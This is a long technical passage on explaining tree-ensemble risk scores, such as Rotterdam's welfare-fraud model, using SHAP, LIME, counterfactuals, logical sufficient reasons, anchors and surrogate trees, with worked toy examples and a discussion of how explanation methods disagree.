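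The expected scores below are for a person in the toy model who missed an appointment and recently moved, using all 100 people as background data.

| Facts known | Expected score | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | The average score of the 100 people |
| A only | 0.60 | Half the people have B, so half of 0.9 plus half of 0.3 |
| B only | 0.50 | Half the people have A, so half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1 |
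| A and B | 0.90 | The person's actual score |

If A comes first, it raises the expected score by 0.16, from 0.44 to 0.60, and B adds the remaining 0.30. If B comes first, it adds 0.06, and A then adds 0.40. Averaging over the two orders gives A an attribution of (0.16 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.28 and B an attribution of (0.30 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.18. These sum to 0.46, the difference between the person's score of 0.90 and the average of 0.44.

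A caseworker could easily misread the 0.28 as the amount by which the score would fall without the missed appointment. That would leave a score of 0.62, but the model gives such a person 0.1. Sarpong and Commey report seeing this kind of misreading in published applied work. A SHAP value describes how the model's score departs from an average, and a letter to the person should describe it only that way.

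### How TreeSHAP gets exact values

In a model with 315 variables, like Rotterdam's, the Shapley formula for one variable has a separate term for every subset of the other 314, and the number of terms has 95 digits. For most complex models, analysts therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for tree ensembles, computes exact values by using the structure of the trees.

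*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gave the first detailed proof of how the interventional version of TreeSHAP computes SHAP values. Because SHAP values can be added across trees, the software can handle each tree separately. It can then split each tree into paths from the first question to a leaf. A path contributes its leaf's value to the score if a record meets every condition along the way, and nothing otherwise. The software also compares the person with one background record at a time and averages the results.

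That leaves a single path and two records. Filling in unknown facts means taking some values from the person and the rest from the background record. No such mixture can reach the leaf if neither record meets one of the conditions, or if two conditions on one variable would need values from different records. The path then contributes nothing. In all other cases, a mixture reaches the leaf only if, for each variable where just one record meets the conditions, it takes that record's value. Exactly one combination of these variables does so. For each variable, all but one of the terms in the formula are therefore zero, and the software only has to multiply the leaf's value by a weight.

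The toy model is a tree with three leaves, worth 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Compare the person who has both facts with a background person who has neither:

- The leaf worth 0.9 needs A and B from the first person, so each gets half, or 0.45.
- The leaf worth 0.3 needs A from the first person and the absence of B from the second. A gains 0.15 and B loses 0.15.
- The leaf worth 0.1 needs only the absence of A, from the second person, so A loses 0.10.

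In total, A gets 0.50 and B gets 0.30, which add up to the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. Repeating the comparison for the rest of the background data gives the following results.

| Background person has | Number of people | Attribution to A | Attribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Only A | 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only B | 10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Both | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all 100 | | 0.28 | 0.18 |

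The averages match the values from the formula. The rows above them show how much the attributions depend on the background data. An analyst who used only people with neither fact as the background would report 0.50 and 0.30, while one who used only people with both would report zero for each.

Computing time grows in proportion to the number of trees, leaves and background records, so using a large background set used to be slow. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) cites software documentation that recommends 100 to 1,000 background records. The variance of the error is typically inversely proportional to the number of records, so using 1,000 records instead of 100 cuts the typical error to about a third.

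### The path-dependent version

The original TreeSHAP needs no background data. When it reaches a split on an unknown variable, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way, which the tree already stores. The algorithm also tracks the proportion of subsets of each size that reach each leaf, because the weights in the SHAP formula depend on subset size. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. Lundberg and colleagues report 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 variables.

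The disadvantage of path-dependent values is that they depend on how training happened to arrange the tree. Filom and colleagues constructed two trees that use the same two variables and give every person the same score, but test the variables in a different order. They chose the numbers so that training would be almost equally likely to produce either tree. For at least 27 percent of people, the path-dependent values rank the two variables in opposite orders in the two trees. The interventional values are identical for both trees because they depend only on the scores.

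This is a serious weakness in a letter to an individual. If two models treat everyone identically, it is hard to defend giving the same person a different main reason under each. The interventional version also has a weakness. It combines the person's data with other people's, which creates the same kind of impossible records as shuffling does. Sarpong and Commey recommend it as the default for tabular data. When columns are structurally linked, they advise also discussing conditional values, for which the analyst fills in unknown facts from people who resemble the person on the known ones. The versions give different attributions even in the toy model.

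### Faster calculations and interaction values

Speed is no longer much of a reason to prefer the path-dependent version. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) presents an algorithm called WOODELF that turns the trees and the whole background set into logical formulas. On a dataset with three million rows, five million background records and 127 variables, it computed all the interventional values in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. The fastest earlier method on any hardware took 44 minutes. A city with 30,000 welfare recipients could use all their records as background data. Very deep trees remain a problem because part of WOODELF's preparatory work grows exponentially with depth.

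The path-dependent version has also become faster. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) replaces the tracking of subset sizes with a probability p that each of the other variables is known. It computes the variable's expected effect at a given p, then averages over all p from 0 to 1, which gives the same answer as averaging over all orders. With the interventional numbers from the toy model, A's effect is 0.16 if B is unknown and 0.40 if B is known, so its expected effect is 0.16 + 0.24p. The average over p is 0.28, as before.

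For a real tree, the effect is a more complicated polynomial in p. In their experiments, evaluating this polynomial at eight fixed points was enough to reach the limit of the computer's precision. On twelve test models, the method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the original TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. XGBoost (2026) adopted the method in version 3.3.0 in July.

The same work sped up the calculation of interaction values even more, making it between 3.8 and 58 times as fast for pairs of variables. An interaction value separates the effect of two variables in combination from the effect of each alone. In the toy model, A alone raises the expected score by 0.16 and B alone by 0.06. Together they raise it by 0.46, so the remaining 0.24 comes from their interaction. Ordinary SHAP values split this 0.24 evenly, so A gets 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28 and B gets 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18. With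 more variables, the calculation averages the interaction over all the sets of other variables that might be known.

A letter that gave only the two SHAP values would not show that more than half of this person's gap comes from the combination. Interaction values are hard to report because there are so many of them. A model with 315 variables has 49,455 pairs, and somebody has to choose which to mention. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) extends the calculation to combinations of any size, which makes this choice even harder.

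All these algorithms compute their values exactly or nearly so, but exact values do not guarantee that a reader can draw conclusions about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove that for trees of unlimited depth, a reader can infer nothing about the model's other predictions from SHAP values.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to work with any model that returns a score, without using the model's internal structure. LIME explains a person's score by finding a simple formula that approximates the model for people similar to them.

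The analyst first turns the person's file into yes-or-no statements that a reader can understand, such as "missed an appointment" or "is under 27". The software then makes thousands of altered copies of the file by switching off randomly chosen statements, runs each copy through the model and records the score. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width that the analyst sets, so closer copies count more. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02.

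Finally, the software fits a simple model to the weighted copies. Ribeiro and colleagues express the aim as finding the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, π stands for the weights, L is the weighted sum of squared differences between the scores from f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In their version, g is a weighted sum of at most K statements. The software first selects the K statements with Lasso, which pushes small coefficients to zero. It then fits their coefficients by least squares, and these coefficients are the explanation. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

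A LIME explanation is short by design, which helps the reader, but it is not guaranteed to match the model's score. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* applied LIME to a boosted model trained on simulated data, in which four variables mattered and eight were noise. For a person with a median score, the model and LIME's local approximation gave 0.30 and 0.47, not necessarily in that order. For a person near the top of the range, the approximation explained only 40 percent of the variation in nearby scores, and LIME attributed the largest contribution to a noise variable, while TreeSHAP gave that variable only a small share.

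Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the person, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They proposed estimating how well the sum fits the model on the altered copies and showing that estimate to the user. A LIME explanation is hard to defend if it omits either this estimate or the intercept, the starting value that the contributions raise or lower. For the median person in the simulation, the intercept was 0.70, so all the contributions were negative. Someone who saw only the contributions might conclude that every fact in the file had counted in the person's favour.

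LIME is also unstable. Its altered copies are random, so a second run can produce different coefficients for the same person and model. An agency can reproduce its explanation by fixing the random seed (the number that starts the random sequence), but the coefficients still depend on that seed. TreeSHAP is exact and usually fast for tree ensembles, so an agency that uses one has little reason to accept this extra uncertainty. LIME is more useful to an outside auditor who can send records to the model and receive scores but cannot obtain the trees.

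### What the analyst has to record

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It has no official status, but following it would let a second analyst reproduce the numbers. For the toy model, the essential record is that the attributions are exact interventional SHAP values for A and B separately, on the probability scale, with all 100 people as background data. Changing any of these details can change the result.

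Analysts can easily get the version of the method wrong because the software may choose it for them. According to Laberge and Pequignot, the widely used shap package defaults to the interventional version whenever the analyst supplies reference data. XGBoost's own function for SHAP values computes the path-dependent version. Two analysts could therefore report different SHAP values for the same person without either having made a mistake.

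The analyst should also record the software's release number. For path-dependent values of an XGBoost model, the shap package calls XGBoost's code, so the record needs the release numbers of both. XGBoost's *3.4.1 Patch Release* (2026), published in August, includes a fix to SHAP calculations on one type of graphics processor. An agency that has to defend an explanation years later may need to know whether the release it used included such a fix.

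The analyst should record who is in the background data, how many people it contains, and how and when they were selected. Rotterdam's training data held far more irregular cases than a random sample would, so using it as background would probably give a much higher average score than using ordinary recipients. The gap between a high score and that average would then be smaller, leaving less to explain. When a recipient wants to know why the city selected them and not somebody else, a representative sample of recipients is the more natural comparison.

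A boosted model usually adds up log-odds, so its TreeSHAP attributions are usually in log-odds too. An attribution of +1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.90 only to 0.96. A caseworker who sees "+1" can't tell which applies. The medical study *Personalized survival probabilities for SARS-CoV-2 positive patients by explainable machine learning* computed SHAP values in log-odds and converted them to probabilities by linear scaling. This makes the numbers easier to read and preserves their proportions, but computing SHAP values directly for the probability would generally give different proportions. A random forest that averages probabilities avoids this issue because its attributions are already on the probability scale.

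Attributions depend on which model inputs are grouped together as one reason. Software often converts a category such as neighbourhood into a separate yes-or-no column for each possible value, and standard SHAP then gives each column its own attribution. A person who lives in one neighbourhood can therefore receive credit or blame for not living in dozens of others. Adding up these attributions gives a single figure for neighbourhood, but it may differ from the figure SHAP would give if it treated neighbourhood as one variable from the start. Laberge and Pequignot adapted TreeSHAP to treat such columns as one variable, which the shap package did not support at the time.

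The analyst must also choose whether to report attributions for related variables separately or as a group. Suppose that each of Rotterdam's twenty or so language measures added 0.01 to a person's score, while age added 0.08 and a missed appointment 0.05. A list of the two largest individual attributions would name age and the appointment, although the language measures together added about 0.20. Someone who relied on that list would see no reason to challenge the use of language skills.

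## Computing rules and counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation tells a recipient what would have led to a different decision, which attributions do not do, however the analyst groups them. The CJEU suggested such an explanation as a way to comply with the GDPR. A sufficient reason shows which facts were enough to settle the decision, whatever else was in the file. Both explain the decision rather than the score, so the analyst has to know the threshold. In Rotterdam, which selected the top 10 percent, the threshold was the score of the last person selected.

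The table gives both kinds of explanation for everyone in the toy model, where A is a missed appointment, B is a recent change of address, and the agency reviews anyone who scores 0.5 or more.

| Person has | Score | Decision | Smallest change that reverses it | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | Review | Remove A, or remove B | A and B together |
| Only A | 0.3 | No review | Add B | No B |
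| Only B | 0.1 | No review | Add A | No A |
| Neither | 0.1 | No review | Add both A and B | No A, or no B |

For the person with both facts, removing the missed appointment would lower the score to 0.1 and removing the move would lower it to 0.3, so either change would prevent the review. Neither fact is enough by itself to trigger the review, so the only sufficient reason contains both. SHAP gave the appointment 0.28 and the move 0.18. These are correct shares of the score, but a letter that ranked the facts in this order would suggest that the move mattered less, even though the agency would not have reviewed the person without it.

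The last two columns of the table are linked because a sufficient reason must share at least one fact with every smallest change. Otherwise, someone could change the decision while leaving the reason intact. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) points out that this link lets the same algorithms list both kinds of explanation.

### Why following the slope fails

If a model's score changes smoothly, software can find a counterfactual by gradient search. It measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each variable, moves the record a little in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and repeats. In a tree ensemble, a tiny change usually leaves the score the same. Suppose someone has lived at an address for 3,000 days, and the next cut-off in any of the trees is 3,400. Every value in between leads to the same leaves and so to the same score. The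 score then jumps at the cut-off. Because the slope is zero almost everywhere, it gives the search no direction to follow.

One workaround replaces each cut-off with a smooth S-shaped curve so that the search can run. Because the search then uses an approximation of the model, the counterfactual it finds may not reverse the real model's decision.

*Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) describes how the cut-offs divide the space of possible records into boxes, with the ensemble giving the same result to every record in a box. The closest counterfactual is the nearest point of the nearest box that has the other result. Finding it would be easy with few boxes, but in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the depth of the ensemble.

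### Exact search by integer programming

Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, avoid listing the boxes. They write the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

minimise cost(x), subject to F(x) = c*, with x plausible and actionable

Here x is the altered record, F(x) is the ensemble's decision for it, and c* is the decision the person wants. The program describes the route of x through every tree. For each tree and each level, a variable sends the record right if it equals 0 and left if it equals 1. Further constraints make the record reach exactly one leaf per tree and keep its routes compatible, so that it cannot have less than 4,550 days at an address in one tree and more than 5,000 in another. The last constraints require the combined outputs of the leaves to give c*.

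The solver works through combinations of left and right turns. It discards a group of combinations when even the smallest possible change within that group would be larger than the change needed for the best record found so far. Once no group remains, the solver has proved that no counterfactual requires a smaller change than the best one found.

A counterfactual is "actionable" if it respects limits on what a person can change. The analyst can fix some variables, let others move in only one direction, link variables that change together and cap the total time the changes would take. In their experiments, Parmentier and Vidal kept sex fixed and allowed age only to increase.

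Such limits make sense for advice about the future, but they can distort an account of a past decision. If the analyst holds age fixed, the search will never return "you would not have been selected at 45", even when that is the smallest change. A body that wants to know whether a different age would have changed the decision has to run the search again without the limit.

The analyst also has to decide how heavily to weight each change. Parmentier and Vidal allow a separate weight for each variable and each direction of change, and in their speed tests they drew the weights at random. A welfare office would have to decide whether waiting another year before moving is a larger change than attending two more appointments. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, warns in *Annexe 3* that the selected counterfactuals can seem arbitrary when many variables could play a part. Exact search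 removes the arbitrariness from the computation, but the choice of weights remains arbitrary.

The smallest change that alters a forest's decision often produces an improbable record, because the forest's results are close to arbitrary where there is little training data. Parmentier and Vidal therefore add an isolation forest, a set of random trees that separates unusual records from the rest after only a few splits. Their program rejects any counterfactual that this forest isolates too quickly. On a dataset of credit card defaults, none of the counterfactuals found without this check passed it, and adding the check raised the measured size of the change from 0.03 to 0.56. They don't consider this a drawback, because an unrealistic target may not help the person at all.

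With 100 trees of up to five questions each, the search took between 0.5 and 3 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. The plausibility requirement roughly doubled the time. Even in the hardest configurations, with 500 trees, the program finished within two minutes, while two earlier exact methods ran for over five hours without finding an answer.

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compared integer programming with two alternatives. Constraint programming treats each numerical variable as a short list of intervals between cut-offs. MaxSAT uses a logic solver that satisfies every compulsory statement and minimises the total penalty for violating optional ones. On ten datasets, MaxSAT was best for forests in which each tree casts one vote, while constraint programming was best for XGBoost and for forests that average probabilities.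 For an averaging forest of 100 trees, constraint programming's median times ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds by dataset, compared with 6 to 62 seconds for integer programming. With the plausibility requirement, constraint programming took 9 to 43 seconds and integer programming took 26 to 132 seconds.

Much of that gap is set-up time. Khouna and colleagues found that the two methods are about equally fast once the program is built. Their largest dataset had 57 variables and their deepest trees had eight levels, so the results do not quite cover a model as large as Rotterdam's, with 315 variables and up to nine questions per tree.

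### Shortcuts and what they cost

An agency that explains thousands of decisions can do most of the computation in advance. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna and colleagues compute the boxes once, store them in a searchable index and look up the nearest suitable box for each person. For forests of 100 trees, preparation took between 0.2 seconds and about nine minutes. Each of 1,000 exact answers then took 1 to 45 milliseconds, whereas integer programming took between ten minutes and twelve hours for all 1,000.

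They also tested four heuristic methods, which search faster or more simply but do not guarantee the smallest change.

| Method | Where it searches | People left without a valid answer | Average distance, relative to the smallest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature tweaking | Other paths within one tree at a time | 41 to 93% | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| DiCE | Randomly altered records | 1 to 17% | 1.0 to 4.8 |
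| LIRE | Only boxes that contain training records | None | 1.1 to 3.4 |
| EECE | Promising leaves, plus LIRE's boxes | None | 1.0 to 2.3 |

Feature tweaking fails so often because a change that reverses one tree's prediction may not change the others. The distances for feature tweaking and DiCE include only the people for whom the method found a counterfactual. On other datasets, Parmentier and Vidal found that feature tweaking's counterfactuals were up to 31.7 times as far away as necessary.

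Averages understate how much these errors matter to a public body, because the errors are larger for some people than for others. One recipient may be told that two years at the same address would have been enough, while another in a similar position is told five, even though two would have been enough for them too. This difference comes from the search method, not the model. For ensembles of the size tested, saving a few seconds is a poor reason to accept it.

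### What happens when the agency retrains the model

A counterfactual describes one particular model, so it may no longer hold when an agency replaces that model, as Rotterdam did every year. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) trained XGBoost on German credit data, computed counterfactuals, then retrained the model after deleting a single record. Depending on the method used, between 72.8 and 92.5 percent of the counterfactuals still led to the desired result. The method with the highest rate returns the nearest real person with the desired result.

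In *Don't Explain Noise*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022) trained two random forests of 100 trees each on the same records, so that only the random draws differed. They then checked whether exact counterfactuals for the first forest also worked in the second. The share that did ranged from 17 to 92 percent across eight datasets and was below 50 percent on five of them.

This happens because the search for the smallest change stops as soon as a bare majority of trees favours the person. If each newly grown tree has about a 50 percent chance of agreeing, a new forest has about the same chance of favouring the person. A larger forest does not help, because the search still stops at a bare majority. Forests of 400 trees gave essentially the same results.

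Requiring a larger majority of trees to favour the altered record makes a counterfactual more likely to survive retraining. If 57 percent of all the trees the training procedure could grow favour the altered record, a new forest of 100 trees will also favour it at least nine times in ten. Forel and colleagues estimate that percentage from the trees already in the forest, adding a margin for error when needed. This made the counterfactuals much more durable while only slightly increasing their distance from the original records. Requiring the altered records to be plausible did not have the same effect.

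Dutta and colleagues instead score a set of records near the counterfactual and require a high average score with little variation. Nearly all their counterfactuals remained valid after retraining, although the method did not work well on the one dataset where Forel and colleagues tried it. No method can protect against every new model, because Dutta and colleagues prove that for any tree ensemble there is another one that invalidates all its counterfactuals for a given dataset.

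An agency could record its advice and honour it under the new model. Dutta and colleagues object that this takes storage and could treat two nearly identical people differently. Storage is a minor problem for a welfare office, but unequal treatment is a real obstacle. A more modest solution is to state in the letter that the counterfactual applies to the past decision and does not guarantee the outcome of the next one. The counterfactual then remains true of the model the agency applied. Forel and colleagues would still call a fragile counterfactual noise, and it is a poor guide to any lasting pattern in the data.

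### Proving that a reason is sufficient

Logicians call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation or a prime implicant. Let v be the person's record and c the decision. A set S of variables is a sufficient reason if

for every possible record x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then the decision for x is c

and if no smaller set within S has this property. Trying every possible record is out of the question. Izza and Marques-Silva instead translate a random forest into statements for a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of true-or-false statements can all hold at once. The procedure has four steps:

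1. Turn every variable into true-or-false statements, using the intervals between the forest's cut-offs for numerical ones.
2. Write each path as a rule: if all its conditions hold, the tree votes for the result in its leaf.
3. Add a statement that counts the votes and requires the majority to go against the actual decision.
4. Add the person's facts. The statements now contradict one another, because the real record led to the real decision. Remove one fact and run the solver again. If the contradiction remains, the fact was unnecessary. If the solver finds a record with a different decision, put the fact back.

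In the toy model, removing the missed appointment lets the solver find someone who has only moved and scores 0.1, and removing the move lets it find someone who scores 0.3, so both facts stay in the reason. Each variable needs only one check, but when several sufficient reasons exist, the order of removal determines which one the agency reports.

Izza and Marques-Silva prove that checking whether a set is a sufficient reason is DP-complete, so a method that is fast for every forest is very unlikely to exist. In their tests, though, computing an explanation was usually fast. They used 32 datasets with 4 to 64 variables, and forests of 100 trees between three and eight levels deep. The largest forest had 44,304 nodes, and the largest formula had 88,696 statements. On an ordinary laptop, explanations took under a second on average for all but three datasets, and the slowest took 14.6 seconds.

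Judging from the counts of solver answers, the explanations averaged about two of 21 variables on a thyroid dataset, but 36 of 60 on a set of sonar readings. A reason listing 36 variables would be no use in a letter. If a model with 315 variables behaved like the sonar forest, its sufficient reasons would each contain well over a hundred facts.

The encoding also assumes that every tree casts one vote. The widely used scikit-learn package averages the trees' probabilities instead, so Izza and Marques-Silva had to modify it for their tests. An agency with a standard scikit-learn forest could not use their encoding unchanged.

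In a boosted model, each leaf adds its own number to a total, so there are no votes to count. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that Ignatiev and others published in 2022. A MaxSAT solver keeps the chosen facts fixed and looks for the record with the strongest possible total for the other decision. If even that total is too weak to change the decision, the facts are sufficient. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes another approach, which writes the trees as formulas of ordinary arithmetic. Peixoto Chagas et al. chose XGBoost for a medical model in *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (2026), partly because its trees can be extracted and written as logical formulas.

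*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) covers a simpler check, which adds up the worst result each tree could give while the chosen facts hold. If the total still supports the decision, the facts guarantee it. However, the worst result in one tree may require a short stay at an address, while the worst result in another requires a long one. No record can have both, so this check may keep facts that a full search would drop.

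Whichever solver the agency uses, the guarantee covers only the decision, not the score. In the toy model, "no recent move" rules out a review, but the score may be 0.1 or 0.3. The guarantee also covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones such as a 19-year-old with 25 years at one address. A reason may therefore need extra facts to cover records that could never occur. Analysts can exclude these records by adding known constraints to the formula, provided they state which ones.

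The same tools can strengthen a counterfactual, which normally describes only one altered record. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) first find a change that reverses the decision, then compute a sufficient reason for the new decision. This shows which facts have to change, which must stay the same and which no longer matter. For the person in the toy example with both facts, the result would be "without the missed appointment there is no review, whether or not you moved". Of the formats in this section, this one comes closest to a sentence that an official could put in a letter and defend. In tests on XGBoost models and neural networks, these guaranteed counterfactuals generally needed no more changes than ordinary ones.

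### Anchors

An anchor is a rule whose conditions, when met, lead the model to give the same decision with at least a stated probability, for example 95 percent. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, proposed anchors as a more dependable successor. The software makes randomly altered copies of the record that still meet a candidate rule's conditions, runs them through the model and adds conditions until enough copies get the original decision. Like LIME, the method needs only the model's outputs, but Izza and Marques-Silva found that the anchor software took 14 times as long on average as their exact method.

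Analysts judge such rules by precision, the share of matching records that get the stated decision, and by coverage, the share of all records that match. In the toy model, 50 of the 100 people missed an appointment, and the agency reviews 40 of them. The rule "missed an appointment, therefore reviewed" has a precision of 80 percent and a coverage of 50 percent. Adding the move to the rule raises precision to 100 percent and lowers coverage to 40 percent. With a precision target of 75 percent, the software could return the first rule, which leaves out the move.

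Precision also depends on how the software draws the altered copies. If it draws the address history without regard to the appointment, only half the copies will have a recent move, and the precision of the one-fact rule falls from 80 to 50 percent. An anchor without its target, its precision and its sampling method is therefore incomplete. (How much a reader can infer from an anchor about the rest of the model is a separate question, which Günther and colleagues also study.)

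*gbt-HIPS* (2021) presents a method that builds similar rules from the boosted trees themselves. The method follows the person's path through each tree, keeps the paths that support the outcome, and combines their most informative conditions. For one person in an income dataset, it produced a rule with two conditions, 53.8 percent coverage and 98.8 percent precision. Across nine datasets, average precision ranged from 85 to 98 percent. At 85 percent, about one in seven people who fit the rule get a different result. That may be acceptable in a summary for managers, but in a letter the rule would look like a policy that the agency does not follow.

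### Surrogate trees

A surrogate tree is a single small decision tree that imitates the whole ensemble. The analyst runs many records through the ensemble and trains the tree to predict its scores instead of the real outcomes. ICO recommends surrogates for diagnosing models and exposing bias, and suggests measuring their fit with R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

Here f is the ensemble's score for each person, g is the surrogate's, and f̄ is the ensemble's average score. An R² of 1 means the two sets of scores match perfectly. Analysts can also count how often the two models produce the same decision, preferably on records not used to train the surrogate.

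A surrogate of the toy model that uses only the missed appointment gives 0.1 to the 50 people without one and 0.78, their average score, to the 50 people with one. The squared errors add up to 2.88 and the total variation to 14.44, so R² is 0.80. The surrogate also agrees with the model on 90 of the 100 decisions. The other ten decisions are for the people who missed an appointment and did not move, all of whom the surrogate would send to a review that the model does not require. Even for the person who missed an appointment and moved, the surrogate reaches the same decision as the model but leaves out the move.

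A deeper tree would correct these errors, but the depth needed for a real ensemble soon makes the surrogate as hard to read as the original. Zhang, Hóu and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning*, try to improve this trade-off between accuracy and readability by extracting global rules from the ensemble's logic and simplifying them with MaxSAT.

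A single tree can reproduce an ensemble's predictions exactly. Vidal and Schiffer introduced these "born-again" trees in 2020, and *Counterfactual Maps* uses them to obtain the boxes it searches. For the harder datasets in those experiments, the exact tree apparently had more than a million boxes. A computer can search a tree of that size in milliseconds, but it is far too large for a caseworker to read.

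## When explanation methods disagree

Two explanation methods can give different accounts of the same score from the same model. A caseworker's screen might list age as the main reason a recipient was selected, while the letter to the recipient, produced with different software, lists housing first. To decide which account to use, the agency has to know how much the two differ and why.

### Measuring disagreement

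Suppose two methods explain one person's score with the following attributions, ordered by size regardless of sign.

| Position | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age, +0.20 | Age, −0.18 |
| 2 | Missed appointment, +0.12 | Housing, +0.11 |
| 3 | Language, +0.08 | Missed appointment, +0.09 |
| 4 | Housing, +0.05 | Language, +0.04 |
| 5 | Messages, +0.01 | Messages, +0.02 |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they regarded as a disagreement, then defined six measures of agreement in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. The table below gives these measures for this example, where the top variables are the three with the largest attributions.

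| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top variables that appear in both lists | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of variables that both methods put in the same order | 0.80 |
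| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] | 0.70 |

In the last row, d is the difference between a variable's positions in the two lists, and n is the number of variables. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is the share of pairs of variables in the same order in both lists minus the share in reverse order, which gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Both correlations range from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

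The same two explanations therefore score anywhere between 0 and 0.8. In a letter, the difference in sign would do the most harm, because the recipient would read in one version that their age counted against them and in the other that it counted in their favour. One of the data scientists had seen this happen with a refused loan, where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

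None of the six measures compares the sizes of the attributions. All but one of the data scientists thought sizes were not comparable across methods, and the toy model shows why. For the person with both a missed appointment and a recent move, the SHAP values add up to 0.46, the difference between the score and the average, while LIME's coefficients estimate how far the score falls when a fact is removed. Those coefficients are 0.80 for the appointment and 0.60 for the move if nearly all the weight goes to the altered copies closest to the person, but 0.50 and 0.30 if every copy counts equally.

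### How data scientists deal with disagreement

In a 2024 journal article, Krishna and colleagues presented the first systematic study of disagreement between explanation methods. The study included 25 data scientists, all from American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models. One dataset covered 4,937 defendants with risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American judges use to estimate the chance of reoffending. Another covered 1,000 German loan applicants, and the other two were news articles and photographs. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants.

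There is much less evidence on tree ensembles. Four of the six methods use the slope of the score, which is zero almost everywhere in a tree ensemble, so only LIME and KernelSHAP were left. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that works with any model and usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets. Krishna and colleagues applied both methods to a random forest and a boosted model with 50 trees each, and report that the methods disagreed to a similar degree on the two models.

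The methods generally disagreed more about the loan applicants, who were described by 20 variables, than about the COMPAS defendants, who were described by seven. This is partly because any two top-five lists drawn from seven variables share at least three, so feature agreement for the defendants could not fall below 0.6.

A second group of 25 people, from universities and companies, compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network. According to the study's appendix, the researchers showed each pair of methods on the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best. Even so, participants answered 68 percent of the time that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. About a third of their reasons for choosing which explanation to rely on concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the result matched their intuition.

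Fourteen of these participants had seen explanation methods disagree in their own work. Seven resolved the disagreements with a personal rule, such as using the method with the best documentation. Five had no way to resolve them, and two measured how faithful each explanation was to the model. These numbers are small, but relying on intuition is particularly bad in public decisions. If a caseworker rejects the explanation that names age because they expect missed appointments to matter, they may be discarding the only sign that the model relies on age.

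### SHAP and LIME on one credit model

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-risk model from four boosted tree models and a neural network, trained on a dataset of 32,581 loan applications. They ranked the model's 17 input columns with SHAP, using 100 applicants, and with LIME, using 50.

The two top-ten lists had eight columns in common, but two random selections of ten from the 17 columns would share about six on average, and eight or more about one time in twenty. The methods agreed on the order of only 20 of the 28 pairs of shared columns and reversed the other eight (Kendall's tau = 0.43). With so few columns, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18).

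Even 0.43 overstates the agreement, because the calculation leaves out any column that appears in only one of the lists. LIME's top column, which recorded whether the applicant owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. Only one column was in both methods' top three.

Some of the gap may come from the data format. The software had split home ownership into several yes-or-no columns, so LIME could have attributed to "owns" an effect that SHAP attributed to "rents". Different samples of applicants may also have contributed. Still, the choice of method seems to have mattered more here than the choice of model, since SHAP rankings for the five component models had an average tau of 0.78. However, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found a lower average rank correlation of 0.68 between different tree models.

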